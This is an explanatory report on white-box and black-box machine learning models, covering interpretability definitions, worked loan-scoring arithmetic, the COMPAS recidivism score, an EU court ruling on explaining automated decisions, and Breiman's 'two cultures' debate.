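# White-box and black-box machine learning models: what transparency means and why combining models reduces it

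## Basic models and the terms white box and black box

In machine learning, a white-box model is one whose computation is open to inspection and simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A black-box model is one whose computation a person can't follow, either because its owner hides it or because it is too complex. Short linear formulas and small decision trees usually count as white boxes, while large neural networks and collections of hundreds of trees usually count as black boxes. The distinction matters when someone is accountable for a prediction, such as when a bank refuses a loan or a judge consults a risk score before setting bail. Many practitioners also believe that the most accurate models tend to be black boxes, so users must give up some understanding to gain accuracy. Whether this is true seems to depend a good deal on the kind of data. This report is mainly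 about tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with a stated meaning for each column.

### A model small enough to check by hand

A trained model is a function. It takes the values of some features, which are input variables such as a person's income or age, and returns a prediction. The function contains parameters, which are numbers set by a training procedure rather than directly by a person. The procedure searches for values that make the predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model computes a prediction for a new case by arithmetic on the parameters and the case's feature values.

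Take a lender who wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, and suppose that training on past loans has produced this (invented) model:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × late payments + 2 × debt ratio

The features are the number of late payments on the applicant's record and the debt ratio, here the share of income that goes to repaying debt. The parameters are −3, 0.8 and 2. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value, negative or positive. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts log-odds z back to a probability.

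An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 has log-odds of −3 + 1.6 + 1 = −0.4. The probability of default is then 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40. With one late payment, the log-odds fall to −1.2 and the probability to about 0.23.

That is the model's entire calculation, and anyone can repeat it with a calculator. The formula also shows how the prediction would change with different inputs. Each late payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default, whatever the debt ratio, and so multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.30, the applicant with two late payments can work out that a debt ratio below about 0.28 would have led to approval.

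A check of this kind covers only the model. The applicant can verify that the lender multiplied by 0.8, but judging whether 0.8 is a good number requires data. The statistician Leo Breiman warned in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly.

### Measuring accuracy

Reproducing the training cases is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because a model with enough parameters can fit almost anything. The control engineer Lennart Ljung (2007) writes in *Identification of Nonlinear Systems* that the real test is fresh data. The usual practice is therefore to set some cases aside before training and measure accuracy only on those.

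Two examples come from Breiman's work as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, which Breiman split at random into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. His decision tree, which drew on a set of 1,500 yes–no questions about the spectrum, was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. An earlier project tried to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. The training set was the first five years of data and the test set was the last two, because a forecast has to predict later values from past data. The final model, developed using large linear regressions, gave too many false alarms, and Breiman considered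 the project a failure.

If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts "no default" for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. Many comparisons therefore report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defaulters whom the lender catches against the share of good borrowers whom it wrongly flags, at each cut-off for refusing a loan. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half.

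Suppose the lender holds out five borrowers. Four have a debt ratio of 0.5 and zero, one, two and three late payments, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.12, 0.23, 0.40 and 0.60. The fifth has no debts and no late payments, and gets 0.05. The borrowers with one and three late payments defaulted. Pairing each of these two with each of the three others makes six pairs, and the defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would not change it, even if the halved probabilities were badly wrong.

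### The main families of models

Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as the size of a loss, as a weighted sum of the features: y = b0 + b1x1 + … + bnxn. Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum to predict the log-odds of an outcome, which are then converted to a probability. The loan model is a logistic regression with two features.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes–no questions. For example, the answer to "More than one late payment?" determines the next question, perhaps about the debt ratio, and the last answer determines the prediction. Unlike the loan formula, a tree can represent a high debt ratio mattering only for people who have already paid late.

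A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for default is the probability of default, and g sets the scale on which the contributions are added. For a probability, g is usually the log-odds; for a quantity, g often leaves the value unchanged. Training estimates one curve per feature, f1 to fn, from the data. The loan model is the special case in which f1 is 0.8 times the number of late payments and f2 is twice the debt ratio. A GAM with the same features might instead have a late-payment curve on which the first late payment adds 1.2, the second 0.3 and later ones almost nothing. The lender can still check a prediction by hand, by plotting that curve and reading values off it instead of multiplying.

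Random forests and boosted trees are both ensembles, which combine the outputs of several base models, in this case decision trees. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the training rows and with only a random subset of features available at each split, then averages their predictions or takes a vote. Boosting trains trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adding its scaled-down output to the running total. Any one tree may be easy to follow, but each prediction depends on hundreds of them.

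A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and bends the result through a fixed curve. Ljung writes the simplest common kind, with one hidden layer of m units, as a sum of shifted and scaled copies of a single curve:

g(x) = α1σ(β1·x − γ1) + … + αmσ(βm·x − γm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The curve σ also turned log-odds into a probability above, so the loan model amounts to a network with a single unit. With 100 units and the same two features, the network has 400 parameters, and no single one of them gives the effect of a late payment. Deep networks stack many such layers, each feeding the next.

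### From sealed circuits to learned models

The terms "black box" and "white box" are older than software engineering, although *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024), a survey-like paper on software that adapts to its context, describes them as terms from that field. W. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) traces the problem of the black box to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input terminals, to which any voltage may be applied, and output terminals, and has to deduce what is inside. Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing. According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, practitioners of cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in machines and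 animals, took over the concept in the 1950s and 1960s, after electronic engineers had already described it, and extended it to the human brain.

Ashby's observer can learn about the box only by reworking a record of its inputs and outputs. That record can be enough to predict what the box will do next, but not to determine how it is wired. Ashby, citing Claude Shannon, points out that indefinitely many different networks behave exactly like a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both energised. Likewise, an applicant who could submit forms all day without seeing the loan model's formula would never find out whether the lender's computer multiplies by 0.8 and 2 or looks up the answers in a long table.

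The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined the black box and its counterpart, the white box, in his preface to the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics* (1948). A black box performs a definite operation, but we need not know anything about the structure that performs it. A white box is a network whose builder has set the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener wanted to use white boxes to imitate black ones. His method feeds the same random noise into an unknown circuit and a bank of known circuits, then averages the products of their outputs to find how much weight each known circuit should get. The weighted bank then behaves like the unknown circuit, though its internal structure may be very different. Wiener also remarked that the two terms were "of not very well determined usage", and this is still true.

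Engineers who model physical systems kept the idea of a plan known in advance. They build a white-box model from theory, by writing down the physical laws that connect the variables and letting software organise the equations. A black-box model is a flexible function fitted to measurements without any particular insight into how the data arose. Ljung's *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems* names the models in between by shade, from off-white (physical equations with a few unknown constants) through smoke-grey and steel-grey to slate. By this standard the loan model is a black box, because its parameters came from past loans and its form is not based on a theory of default. Giordano and Sjöberg's *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification* compares ways of modelling a real system of connected tanks, and the simplest are linear black-box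 models. That phrase can sound contradictory to machine learning readers, who usually count linear models as white boxes.

In software testing, the terms instead describe what the tester knows about a program's internal structure. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines white-box testing as a method that assumes explicit and substantial knowledge of that structure, and black-box testing as one that assumes none. Testers can use both methods on the same program, so the terms don't indicate how complicated it is.

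In statistics, meanwhile, the black box was nature, which Breiman pictured as a box with inputs x on one side and responses y on the other. He divided modellers by how they treated the inside of the box. Most statisticians (98%, by his estimate) assumed a mechanism, such as linear or logistic regression. A small minority left the mechanism unknown and looked for any function that predicted well. Breiman gave both decision trees and neural nets as examples of such functions.

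Machine learning now separates decision trees from neural networks. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework* lists decision trees and linear regression among the common white-box models, and deep neural networks, support vector machines and large language models among the black-box ones. Trees have changed little since 2001, but the terms once described how much theory went into a model and now describe whether a person can read the result. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes white-box models as having a structure that lets people understand the logic behind a decision, but adds that this structure can grow very large and complex. Trees with five questions and five thousand questions are the same type of model, but the larger one would be of little use to a loan applicant.

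Current definitions still include the older sense alongside the newer one. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) counts a model as a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or known but not understandable by humans. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same division, defining a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Both definitions cover a lack of access, where the observer cannot see the parameters and code. The loan formula locked in a bank's computer is an example, since it could be followed if it were visible. They also cover a lack of followability, where someone who can see the parameters and code still cannot trace how the inputs became the output, as with a published network that has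 millions of parameters.

People can disagree about whether the same model is a white box if some mean that its computations can be inspected and others mean that a person can understand it. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on how to certify machine-learning applications, argues that even very complex models are "in fact white boxes", because an examiner can trace every internal computation down to the last bit. This position is consistent, since the paper deliberately leaves interpretability out of its definition. But under that definition, almost any neural network whose parameters are available is a white box, including the kind that Rudin gives as the standard example of a black box.

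## What an outside observer must be able to see

Transparency is the degree to which an observer with access to a model can follow how its inputs became its output. A neural network with public parameters offers full access but little transparency. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford question the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works. This assumption does little harm with models as small as the loan formula, but it misleads observers of larger ones.

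In 2016, Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why a machine learning model may be opaque to an observer. A company or a state may keep it secret. The observer may lack the training to read code and mathematics. Or the model may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert can't follow it. Publication deals with secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for missing training. Neither helps much with the third problem, which leaves a choice between using a simpler model and accepting a partial account of the complex one.

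### Lipton's three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and much of the later literature uses these definitions.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula is easily simulatable. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacity is so limited that people could disagree only within a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is simulatable just because of its type. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

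A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan formula, 0.8 is the amount each late payment adds to the log-odds of default. A model whose features are anonymous or heavily processed is not decomposable, even if its formula is short. Lipton also warns that a parameter's apparent meaning can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

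Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. This gives some assurance to a lender who retrains a model every month without supervision. People often train deep networks successfully, but they can't guarantee in advance that the procedure will work on a new problem.

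This last term has since changed meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a model generates its output, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past case and copies its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly bases it on whether the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. The change affects how neural networks are classified. A network with public weights fails Lipton's test because nobody can guarantee that its training will work, but it arguably passes the 2026 version because anyone can inspect every step of its arithmetic.

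*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) makes the stronger claim that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. On Lipton's definitions this looks false. A neural network with two features and two hidden units has fewer than ten parameters, so a person with a calculator could run it in a few minutes. But neither unit has to correspond to anything a banker could name, and training from different random starting points may end at different parameters. The 2019 paper can avoid this counterexample because it defines simulatability more strictly. It requires that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole, which is hardly possible when the parts mean nothing. So "simulatable" can mean either that a person can carry out the model's arithmetic or that a person can reason about the model, and only the second comes close to understanding.

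### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel raises a different problem with simulatability. Following one input to its output doesn't make a whole model transparent, since that path might be an easy one, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path, but nobody could check an endless number of possible inputs one at a time. Creel argues that the observer needs to know how the model's parts relate.

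Creel leaves aside secrecy and lack of expertise, and asks what a skilled observer can still fail to know about a computer system. The answer has three parts:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

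An observer can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the bank publishes its loan formula, but its program treats a missing debt ratio as zero. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 should get a default probability of 0.40. If the ratio is missing from the file, the program returns 0.20 and the bank approves the loan. The published formula is correct, so nobody could find the fault by studying it. Similarly, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that the field hadn't known about.

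Run transparency covers faults that don't appear in the code. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can corrupt stored data by flipping individual bits. The equivalent fault in a risk score is usually a mistyped number. Lipton's three senses of transparency cover the model and its training, but not the data that a clerk entered for a particular person.

### Five hard cases

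The definitions give the same result for the loan formula but different results for models that are simple in one respect and not in another. In the table, "training understood" has Lipton's meaning.

| Model | Outside access | Simulatable | Decomposable | Training understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scorecard with five lines | No | Only by its owner | Only by its owner | Only by its owner, if at all |
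| Published tree with about 1,000 nodes | Yes | One case yes, the whole tree no | Yes, if the features have names | In part |
| Linear model with 500 named features | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Linear model with five unnamed scores | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neural network with downloadable weights | Yes | No | No, except perhaps its inputs | No |

A tree with about 1,000 nodes has about 500 questions and 500 end points. If the tree is balanced, a prediction for any one applicant uses only about nine of the questions. Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work of a single prediction. This tree satisfies the second version but not the first. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules. The tree's training is easy to describe, but its results are hard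 to vouch for. Standard methods add one question at a time, and Rudin objects that they can produce 200 conditions where five would have been equally accurate.

The 500-feature model needs about 500 multiplications and 500 additions per prediction. At ten seconds per operation, a person with a calculator would need nearly three hours. But they could work out the effect of lowering the debt ratio by 0.1 with one multiplication, because each feature contributes separately.

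Which of the two models is more transparent depends on who is asking and what they want to know. An applicant who wants to know how the tree reached its result can read nine answers, while the linear model's result is the sum of 500 contributions, many of them tiny. A regulator may want to know whether an extra late payment can ever lower the predicted risk. The regulator can learn this from the sign of one weight in the linear model, but would have to compare end points throughout the tree. A programmer with a copy of the tree could write a short script to do this, so on this question the tree is fairly transparent to the programmer but opaque to the applicant.

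In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's later account, as Creel reports it, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't then know everything relevant about it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who face them. Both uses have a basis, since the tree has 500 questions whoever reads it, but whether that is too many depends on the reader. A complete claim of transparency therefore has to name an observer and a question. The model is transparent to that observer on that question if the observer can use access to work out the answer from the model itself in the time available.

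With the model that uses five unnamed scores, an applicant learns little from checking the arithmetic. If a data vendor supplies the scores under the labels S1 to S5, the applicant can check the sum in a minute and see that S3 was the deciding factor, but still not know what to do about it.

An observer can download a network's weights and still not understand how it works. A network with 7 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight each time it runs. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would take about 220 years to work through a single run. Creel notes that someone with a network's weights can follow an image through thousands of units to its final label and still not know why the network got it right, or how much each unit contributed. Lipton notes that networks often have inputs that are easier to understand, because they take raw data such as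 words or lightly processed measurements, whereas a linear model may need heavily engineered features to predict as well. The linear model's inputs may then be harder to understand than the network's, even though its training is better understood.

Mixed results like these have led several writers to give up on a single concept of interpretability. Lipton thinks the word covers several distinct ideas, so a claim about interpretability means little until someone defines the term. Rudin thinks the right definition varies by field and that an all-purpose one is impossible. For tabular data, Rudin often favours sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

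The philosopher Tim Räz reached a related view in *ML Interpretability: Simple Isn't Easy* by examining models that are usually called simple. He found that linear models, decision trees and GAMs become interpretable in different ways, but that one can say clearly what interpretability amounts to in each. The tree and the 500-feature model seem to support this, since a reader follows a path through the tree but isolates a single weight in the 500-feature model. The label "white box" still isn't arbitrary, because the loan formula meets every definition for nearly any observer and a deep network fails almost all of them. People disagree about the models in between, and most of that disagreement goes away once they say which question they want answered.

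### COMPAS: a simple score behind a locked door

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a set of scores that US courts and parole boards use to judge how likely a person is to reoffend. Experts at a company called Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed it by hand. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the documented formula for violent reoffending, which amounts to this:

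raw score = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation and education + w5 × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, which each condense several questionnaire answers into one number. The software then converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10, relative to a local population. The documentation lists the questions behind each subscale, but not the weights w1 to w5 or the rule that turns answers into subscales.

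If this description is right, COMPAS is about as complicated as the loan model with a few extra terms. Rudin concludes that it is a black box only because it is proprietary, a form of opacity Burrell calls secrecy, and that it would be interpretable if the company released it.

As Rudin and colleagues put it, seeing the inputs isn't enough unless the scoring mechanism is visible too. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He later found an error in one of the inputs and went back to the board with the same faulty score, but he couldn't show that the error had made any difference because he didn't know the weights. If a bank had wrongly recorded two late payments instead of one, a loan applicant with the formula could show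 that the correction lowers the default probability from 0.40 to 0.23, below the cut-off of 0.30.

Nobody outside the company's customers can say how often such errors occur, and the best-known estimate is calculated from assumptions. Rudin assumes that clerks mistype 1% of entries and that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per questionnaire, in which case over half of all questionnaires would contain a mistake. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.) In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 article, the company, equivant, denies that the risk model uses 137 inputs and states that the vast majority are "needs factors", which are not used in the prediction.

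The company's objection has some merit. By Rudin and colleagues' count, each of the two recidivism scores depends on 26 questionnaire items, through its subscales, and two ages, or 28 inputs in all. At the same assumed error rate, about 25% of scores would rest on at least one wrong entry. That is well below 73%, but still troubling if the 1% is realistic, and no one has measured the rate for COMPAS. Publishing the formula wouldn't prevent these errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a much simpler scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. A published formula does make errors easier to find and their effects possible to prove.

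The usual defence of secrecy is that companies need it to recover the cost of developing a good model. Rudin answers with a rule list short enough for a judge to memorise, which a program called CORELS derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin, whose own group works on CORELS, reports that it has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS on the Broward data. If so, secrecy did not give the courts a more accurate model, at least in that county. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists three problems that secrecy did cause: possible violations of due process, the difficulty of checking inputs, and the lack of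 any independent guarantee of fairness or performance.

### Why a formula is not yet an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025, case C-203/22) suggests that an affected person needs more than the published formula, contrary to what COMPAS might suggest. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and otherwise pleaded trade secrecy. The information she received even showed her credit standing as very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

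The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't supplied it, and a court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency must disclose. The court's expert proposed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

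The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company can't meet this requirement just by providing a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The Court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons for them. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

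A detailed description of every step makes a model simulatable in the arithmetical sense. The Court in effect decided that this is the wrong test for a person in CK's position. It suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept information on how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. The loan applicant, for example, might be told that one fewer late payment would have brought the risk below the cut-off.

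The ruling doesn't forbid companies to disclose formulas. The Court wrote of a *complex* formula, so it remains open whether the three-rule list would count as its own explanation. The ruling also doesn't require anyone to use a white-box model. A company can run a black box twice to find out how a change in someone's data affects the result. Rudin doubts that such what-if statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

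CK also had reason to wonder whether any explanation from Dun & Bradstreet would be true, because a person without access can't check one. The Court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. Austria's rule automatically excluding access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under the Court's approach, the applicant gets a short account she can use, and the authority or court, which has more time and training, gets the material behind it.

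### What an auditor needs

Companies sometimes offer auditors query access instead, which lets them submit inputs and observe outputs. This can be enough for a small model of known form. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender uses a logistic regression on late payments and debt ratio, and can see the predicted probabilities. The auditor can then recover the entire model with three queries. An applicant with no late payments and no debt has log-odds of −3, which is the intercept. One late payment raises the log-odds to −2.2, so the weight on late payments is 0.8. A debt ratio of 1 with no late payments gives −1, so the weight on debt ratio is 2.

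All of this depends on knowing the model's form. Suppose the model instead uses 20 yes–no features, and a forgotten software patch makes it refuse everyone with one particular combination of answers. There are 2^20 possible combinations, a little over a million. An auditor who submits 10,000 of them at random has less than a 1% chance of hitting the faulty one, but someone reading the code might find the patch in an afternoon. Ashby described the same difficulty long ago for an observer studying a sealed box.

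The researchers who studied COMPAS could not query it. They had the scores of past defendants in Broward County and some of the inputs, but none of the answers on work, education or drug use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to such data and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues objected that this regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. They tested the assumption by looking at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal past. If the documented formula were right, these scores would lie on a straight line, but each extra year lowers the general score by about 0.056 before the age of 33 and by only 0.021 after 50. An analysis that assumes a straight line may therefore wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race.

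Rudin and colleagues conjecture that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But their method requires that, at most ages, some people have the lowest possible value on every subscale, and they couldn't check this for the subscales they had no data on. They say only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the result. Two groups of careful outsiders reached opposite conclusions about race in a score that may be simple enough to work out by hand, and neither could prove its conclusion.

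Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who has a model's weights can attack it more effectively, study its internal workings and retrain it to see what it is capable of. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, which aren't part of the model. The COMPAS case supports this wider request. Rodríguez could have used the weights to show how much a wrong answer mattered, but he had to see the form someone had filled in about him to find that answer.

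## White-box models and classical statistics

Many white-box models are statistical models put to another use. Statisticians were fitting logistic regressions like the loan formula long before anyone spoke of interpretable machine learning. Both fields use the same equation and usually fit it the same way, by searching for the parameters that would have made the defaults and repayments in the data most probable. A statistician reads the parameters as estimates of how defaults arise among borrowers in general, while a machine learner uses the formula to predict whether the next applicant will default and judges it on new cases. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that people often conflate the two aims, and that many disciplines assume a model with high explanatory power will also predict well.

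### One fit, two readings

With a weight of 0.8 on late payments, each additional late payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, which statisticians call an odds ratio. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, the odds are 0.30 with one late payment and 0.67 with two. The probability of default rises from 0.23 to 0.40, so the second late payment makes default about 1.7 times as likely, not 2.2 times. Unlike the odds ratio, the ratio of probabilities varies from one applicant to another.

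An odds ratio also depends on the unit of measurement and assumes that the other features stay fixed. In a worked example in *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, ten more years of age multiply a patient's odds of high blood sugar by about 1.45, while one more year multiplies them by about 1.04. In the loan formula, the debt ratio has the larger weight, 2, but a rise of one whole unit means going from owing nothing to spending all of one's income on repayments. A rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

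The statistician would then ask how precise the 0.8 is. Suppose its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of borrowers to another, is 0.2. The usual 95% confidence interval is then about 0.41 to 1.19, or 1.5 to 3.3 as an odds ratio. The p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if late payments had no weight, is below 0.0001.

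These figures depend on several assumptions. The log-odds must rise in a straight line with each feature, and the two contributions must add up. The borrowers must default independently of one another, which fails if a factory closure ruins a whole town. There must be plenty of cases for each parameter. The analyst must also have chosen the features before looking at the data, because picking the strongest-looking ones makes the p-values too small.

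Machine learning can do without most of this. If the true relation is curved, the formula may still rank applicants well, and a test set will show how well, provided that the test cases resemble future ones and were not used to tune the model. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, accepts the assumption that future cases will be similar for many business and policy settings but calls it "staggeringly strange" for most of science, where researchers want findings that hold up under new conditions. Even in business, the assumption stops holding over time. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, wrote in a comment printed with Breiman's paper that the company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months.

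Hoadley also described a logistic regression he had fitted to credit data, in which only one of the 162 weights had a p-value below 0.05. If none of the 162 were related to the outcome, chance alone should have produced about eight. By the textbook standard the model was worthless, but it predicted very well on its test sample and beat a smaller, more conventional model on samples taken one, two and three years later. A likely reason is that a p-value tests whether one weight adds anything once all the others are in the model. When features overlap, almost any one of them can be dropped with little loss, although dropping them all would ruin the predictions. *Resolving Interpretation Challenges in Machine Learning Feature Selection With an Iterative Approach* reports a milder case from medical data on pain, where regressions often had non-significant weights but were moderately accurate.

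### Breiman's two cultures

Based on this difference in use, Breiman divided the whole profession into data modellers, who assume a mechanism, and algorithmic modellers, who only look for a function that predicts well. He thought the data modellers had published a great many unsupported conclusions.

One study that Breiman criticized examined whether a university underpaid its female staff. A statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found that the weight on gender was significant at the 5% level, which readers accepted as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had asked whether a linear formula could have produced the salaries at all. The standard checks offer little protection against this mistake. When he simulated data with seven features and a controlled amount of curvature, the usual tests did not reject a linear model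 until the curvature was extreme. Two statisticians could therefore fit different models to the same data, pass every check, and reach different conclusions about how the data arose.

His best-known example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features recorded for each. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had analysed the data and identified features 6, 12, 14 and 19 as important. To check how stable this choice was, Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron drew 500 bootstrap samples, picking patients at random with replacement, so a sample might include one patient three times and another not at all. They then repeated a similar selection procedure on each sample. None of the four features was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take the original list too seriously.

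Breiman reanalysed the data and concluded that the method was at fault. A logistic regression on all 19 features misclassified 17.4% of held-out patients, only slightly better than the 20.6% error from predicting that everyone survives. Features 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their standard errors, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest reduced the error to 12.3%. Breiman then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much each tree's errors increased on patients left out of its training data. Shuffling feature 12 or 17 had the largest effect. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better. The two are highly correlated, so once a procedure has selected one, adding the other does little to improve its predictions. Breiman thought this was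 why neither was selected in most of the samples.

The explanation is plausible but less clear-cut than he made it sound. Efron replied that feature 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the samples, hardly more than the 59% for feature 19 alone. Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, advise against the shuffling method because it tends to inflate the importance of correlated features, and features 12 and 17 are correlated. The tests on single features are better evidence, since they don't involve shuffling. Even a logistic regression did better with feature 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19. With 155 patients, though, the gap between the regression and the forest is only about eight people.

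### Cox's reply and the later verdicts

David Cox, for whom a standard model of survival times is named, thought Breiman's picture of the profession was partly a caricature. He preferred to start with a scientific question rather than with data. His main objection was that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. For example, he asked how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, and how cancer rates would change if American doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Held-out data can't answer such questions, so the forecaster needs some idea of the underlying process. Cox conceded, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, and gave short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood warnings as likely examples.

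Breiman agreed about the epidemic and the X-rays. He wrote that when the data bear only indirectly on a question, it is reasonable to combine a simple model with scientific common sense. But he rejected the idea that every problem should start from a formal model, especially problems with thousands of features, as in genetic data. The two disagreed less about the cases they discussed than their tone suggests.

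Kass later sided with Cox. He argued that Breiman held models to an impossible standard by treating them as claims about literal mechanisms, when good statisticians use them to describe regularity and variation and then test them hard for faults. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, political essays from the 1780s. Historians disputed whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace modelled how often each man used 165 selected words, estimated the parameters from 70 papers of agreed authorship, and applied the model to the disputed 12. The results favoured Madison decisively for ten papers and strongly for the other two. They then checked whether correlated words, bad data or their own distributional assumptions might have misled them. The study doesn't fit Breiman's division very well, because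 Mosteller and Wallace used what is clearly a data model to predict a label for new cases.

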